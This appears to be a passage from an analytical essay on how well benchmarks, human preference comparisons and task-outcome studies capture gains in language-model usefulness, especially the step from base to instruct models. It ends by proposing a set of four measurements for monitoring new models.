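Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and IFEval did not exist in 2021. Nobody could have built MT-Bench then, because it relies on GPT-4. IFEval required no newer technology, since a program that counts words and looks for keywords would have been easy to write.

Paired comparisons by people were already available, and OpenAI had used them in its 2020 summarisation study. A developer could have detected a jump as large as an 85% win rate in an afternoon, with only 20 comparisons. A model with that win rate would typically win 17 of them. If the two models were equally good, it would win 17 or more in only about one test in 800.

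The quiz by Lee and colleagues would also have been possible, since researchers had published MMLU in 2020 and OpenAI's customers had access to both GPT-3 and an early instruct model from January 2021. But the field routinely reported progress mostly through automatic scores, and a developer who relied on that routine had no particular reason to recruit a few hundred people.

### Why studies find that benchmarks predict human ratings

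Some recent research seems to contradict this. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) conclude that most standard benchmarks correlate strongly with human ratings and could serve as a cheap substitute for them. They paid 2,104 annotators to compare answers from Llama 2 Chat models with answers from GPT-3.5, on more than 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations. They then compared those ratings with the same models' scores on 160 benchmarks.

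The study collected many human ratings but covered only four models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. They came from one family and one training recipe, so they differed mainly in size, and any two measures that improve with size will correlate strongly. With so few models, rankings can also match by chance. Two unrelated rankings of four models agree perfectly one time in 24. The study compared 160 benchmarks with 55 categories of human rating, so about 370 of the 8,800 pairs would match perfectly by chance if all the rankings were random and independent.

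The same limit affects the study's finding that three underlying dimensions account for the correlations. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each measure's average, which leaves only three of the four models' scores free to vary. Four models therefore could not produce more than three dimensions. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the small sample may limit how far their predictions apply to other models.

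Two of their findings fit the simple model fairly well. Ratings for language assistance, such as making a sentence friendlier, were unrelated to scores on most benchmarks. The benchmark with the second-highest average correlation tests whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with what it would otherwise do, which is close to what distinguishes instruct models from base models.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) found a similar result with more models in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*. They compared the benchmark rankings of 23 chat models with their style-adjusted rankings on Chatbot Arena, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

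| Test | Correlation with the Arena ranking |
|---|---|
| IFEval, lenient marking | 0.919 |
| Arena-Hard (a model judges answers to difficult prompts) | 0.905 |
| MixEval (benchmark questions chosen to resemble users' requests) | 0.816 |
| AlpacaEval (a model judges answers to varied prompts) | 0.761 |
| AlignEval-Claude combined with IFEval | 0.946 |

AlignEval, Liu and colleagues' proposed benchmark, scores a model on how well it judges other models' answers. More surprisingly, IFEval, which uses a program to check word counts and keywords without judging quality, came within a few hundredths of the best combination in the table. MixEval did worse even though its makers matched its questions to real requests, which is further evidence that better-chosen questions would not solve the problem.

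The high correlations come largely from the gap between strong and weak models. Among the study's ten highest-ranked models on the Arena, the correlation between IFEval scores and Arena positions, calculated from the published scores, is only about 0.4. IFEval distinguishes good chatbots from poor ones well but is much less reliable for comparing good ones.

Neither study included base models, which is the main weakness of both as evidence about the base-to-instruct step. Every model they tested had already learned to respond to plain requests. In the terms of the simple model, e was high for all of them, so differences in usefulness came mostly from differences in ability, which benchmarks do measure. We should therefore expect a strong correlation among such models even if benchmarks don't detect changes in e.

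The MMLU and MT-Bench scores that Zheng and colleagues published allow a rough check. Across their eight instruct models, from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, the ordinary correlation between the two tests is 0.88. A straight line fitted to those eight predicts MT-Bench from MMLU with a largest error of 1.4 points. Here is what the same line predicts for the base models:

| Base model | MMLU | MT-Bench predicted from the line | Actual MT-Bench |
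|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.2 | 4.8 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 5.8 | 2.61 |

The line overestimates LLaMA-13B by more than 3 points on a ten-point scale. The sample is small and includes three versions of Vicuna-7B, and GPT-4 graded its own answers, so the exact figures don't matter much. But adding the two base models to the other eight lowers the correlation only to 0.78, which many researchers would still call strong. They could include base models, report that benchmarks predict ratings well, and overlook the largest gap in the data.

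### Long-run indices and changes of prompt

Two measures that people often use to judge the pace of AI progress can't show whether benchmarks alone would detect a jump in usefulness. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmark scores into a single index. Both track successive released models, which usually differ in their base training, instruction training and tools. Neither compares the base and instruct versions of the same model.

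If someone ran that comparison, METR's method would be more likely than Epoch's index to detect the jump. METR's tasks require a model to follow a description and complete the work, and a raw base model would probably drift off task early. Epoch's index depends on how each underlying benchmark poses its questions, so it could miss the jump for the same reason as the scores it combines.

Changing the prompt can also change the same model's benchmark score a great deal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that, with the standard TruthfulQA prompt, automatic judges classified 68.9% of 175B InstructGPT's answers as both true and informative. The share fell to 31.5% when OpenAI's researchers added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

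About 27 of the 37 points lost went to true but uninformative answers, where the model was being cautious, as instructed. The share of false answers also rose by 10 points, which is harder to explain. If someone tested one model with the longer prompt and its successor with the standard one, the score could jump entirely because of the prompt. Neither score measures how often the model does what an ordinary person asks.

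### When strong scores overstate practical value

Benchmarks understated the improvement that users experienced with InstructGPT, but they can also overstate a model's usefulness. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of medical situations. They had to name a condition that might be responsible and decide what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever sources they normally would.

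The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the situations directly. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. The ratio of the two figures is about 0.36, close to the invented value of 0.3 for the base model in the simple example, but these were instruct models, which reliably responded to questions with answers. Users often left out important details, and their final answers didn't always include a correct suggestion from the conversation.

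The result suggests that e depends on both the person and the model, and that it can be high for one task and low for another. TextDavinci helped people a lot with short quiz questions, whose wording they could copy. In the medical task, users had to decide which facts were relevant, which was part of what they needed help with. The three models date from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking for missing details, but higher scores on medical exams wouldn't show whether they are.

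### What a monitoring set would need

Someone who wants to notice the next jump in usefulness, and to know what kind of jump it is, needs at least four measurements of each new model:

- **A benchmark score with fixed elicitation.** The prompts and software stay the same from one model to the next, so a change in the score can't come from a change in the test.
- **A benchmark score with best-effort elicitation.** A team gets a set amount of time and computing to draw out the best performance it can. The limit needs to be part of the published result, because more effort usually finds more ability. OpenAI's contest to write a prefix for GPT-3 was a modest version of this.
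- **Preferences on plain requests.** People compare answers to requests exactly as users typed them. The requests should come partly from people who have used neither model, since users learn to write prompts that suit the model they know.
- **Task outcomes.** Researchers assign people at random to the old model, the new model or no model, then check what they got done and how long it took. Ratings of helpfulness can't replace this, as the crossword results show.

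The measurements are most informative in combination. These are some patterns and their likeliest explanations:

| Best-effort score | Preferences on plain requests | Task outcomes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Up | Up | People can reach existing abilities more easily |
| Up | Up | Up | The model has become more able |
| Up | Flat | Flat | Ordinary requests don't reach the new ability |
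| Flat | Up | Flat | The answers have better style, or the tasks are too easy to show a gain |

Task outcomes are the most expensive of the four to measure, but the cost is manageable. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in correct answers, a study needs about 400 answers per model, and somewhat more if each person gives several. GPT-3's users took two minutes per question, so 400 answers would take around 13 hours of paid work. Longer tasks cost far more, and plain requests are also most likely to fail on them.

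Access is a bigger obstacle for outsiders. Companies with closed models seldom offer the base version, so usually only the developer can compare a model before and after instruction training.
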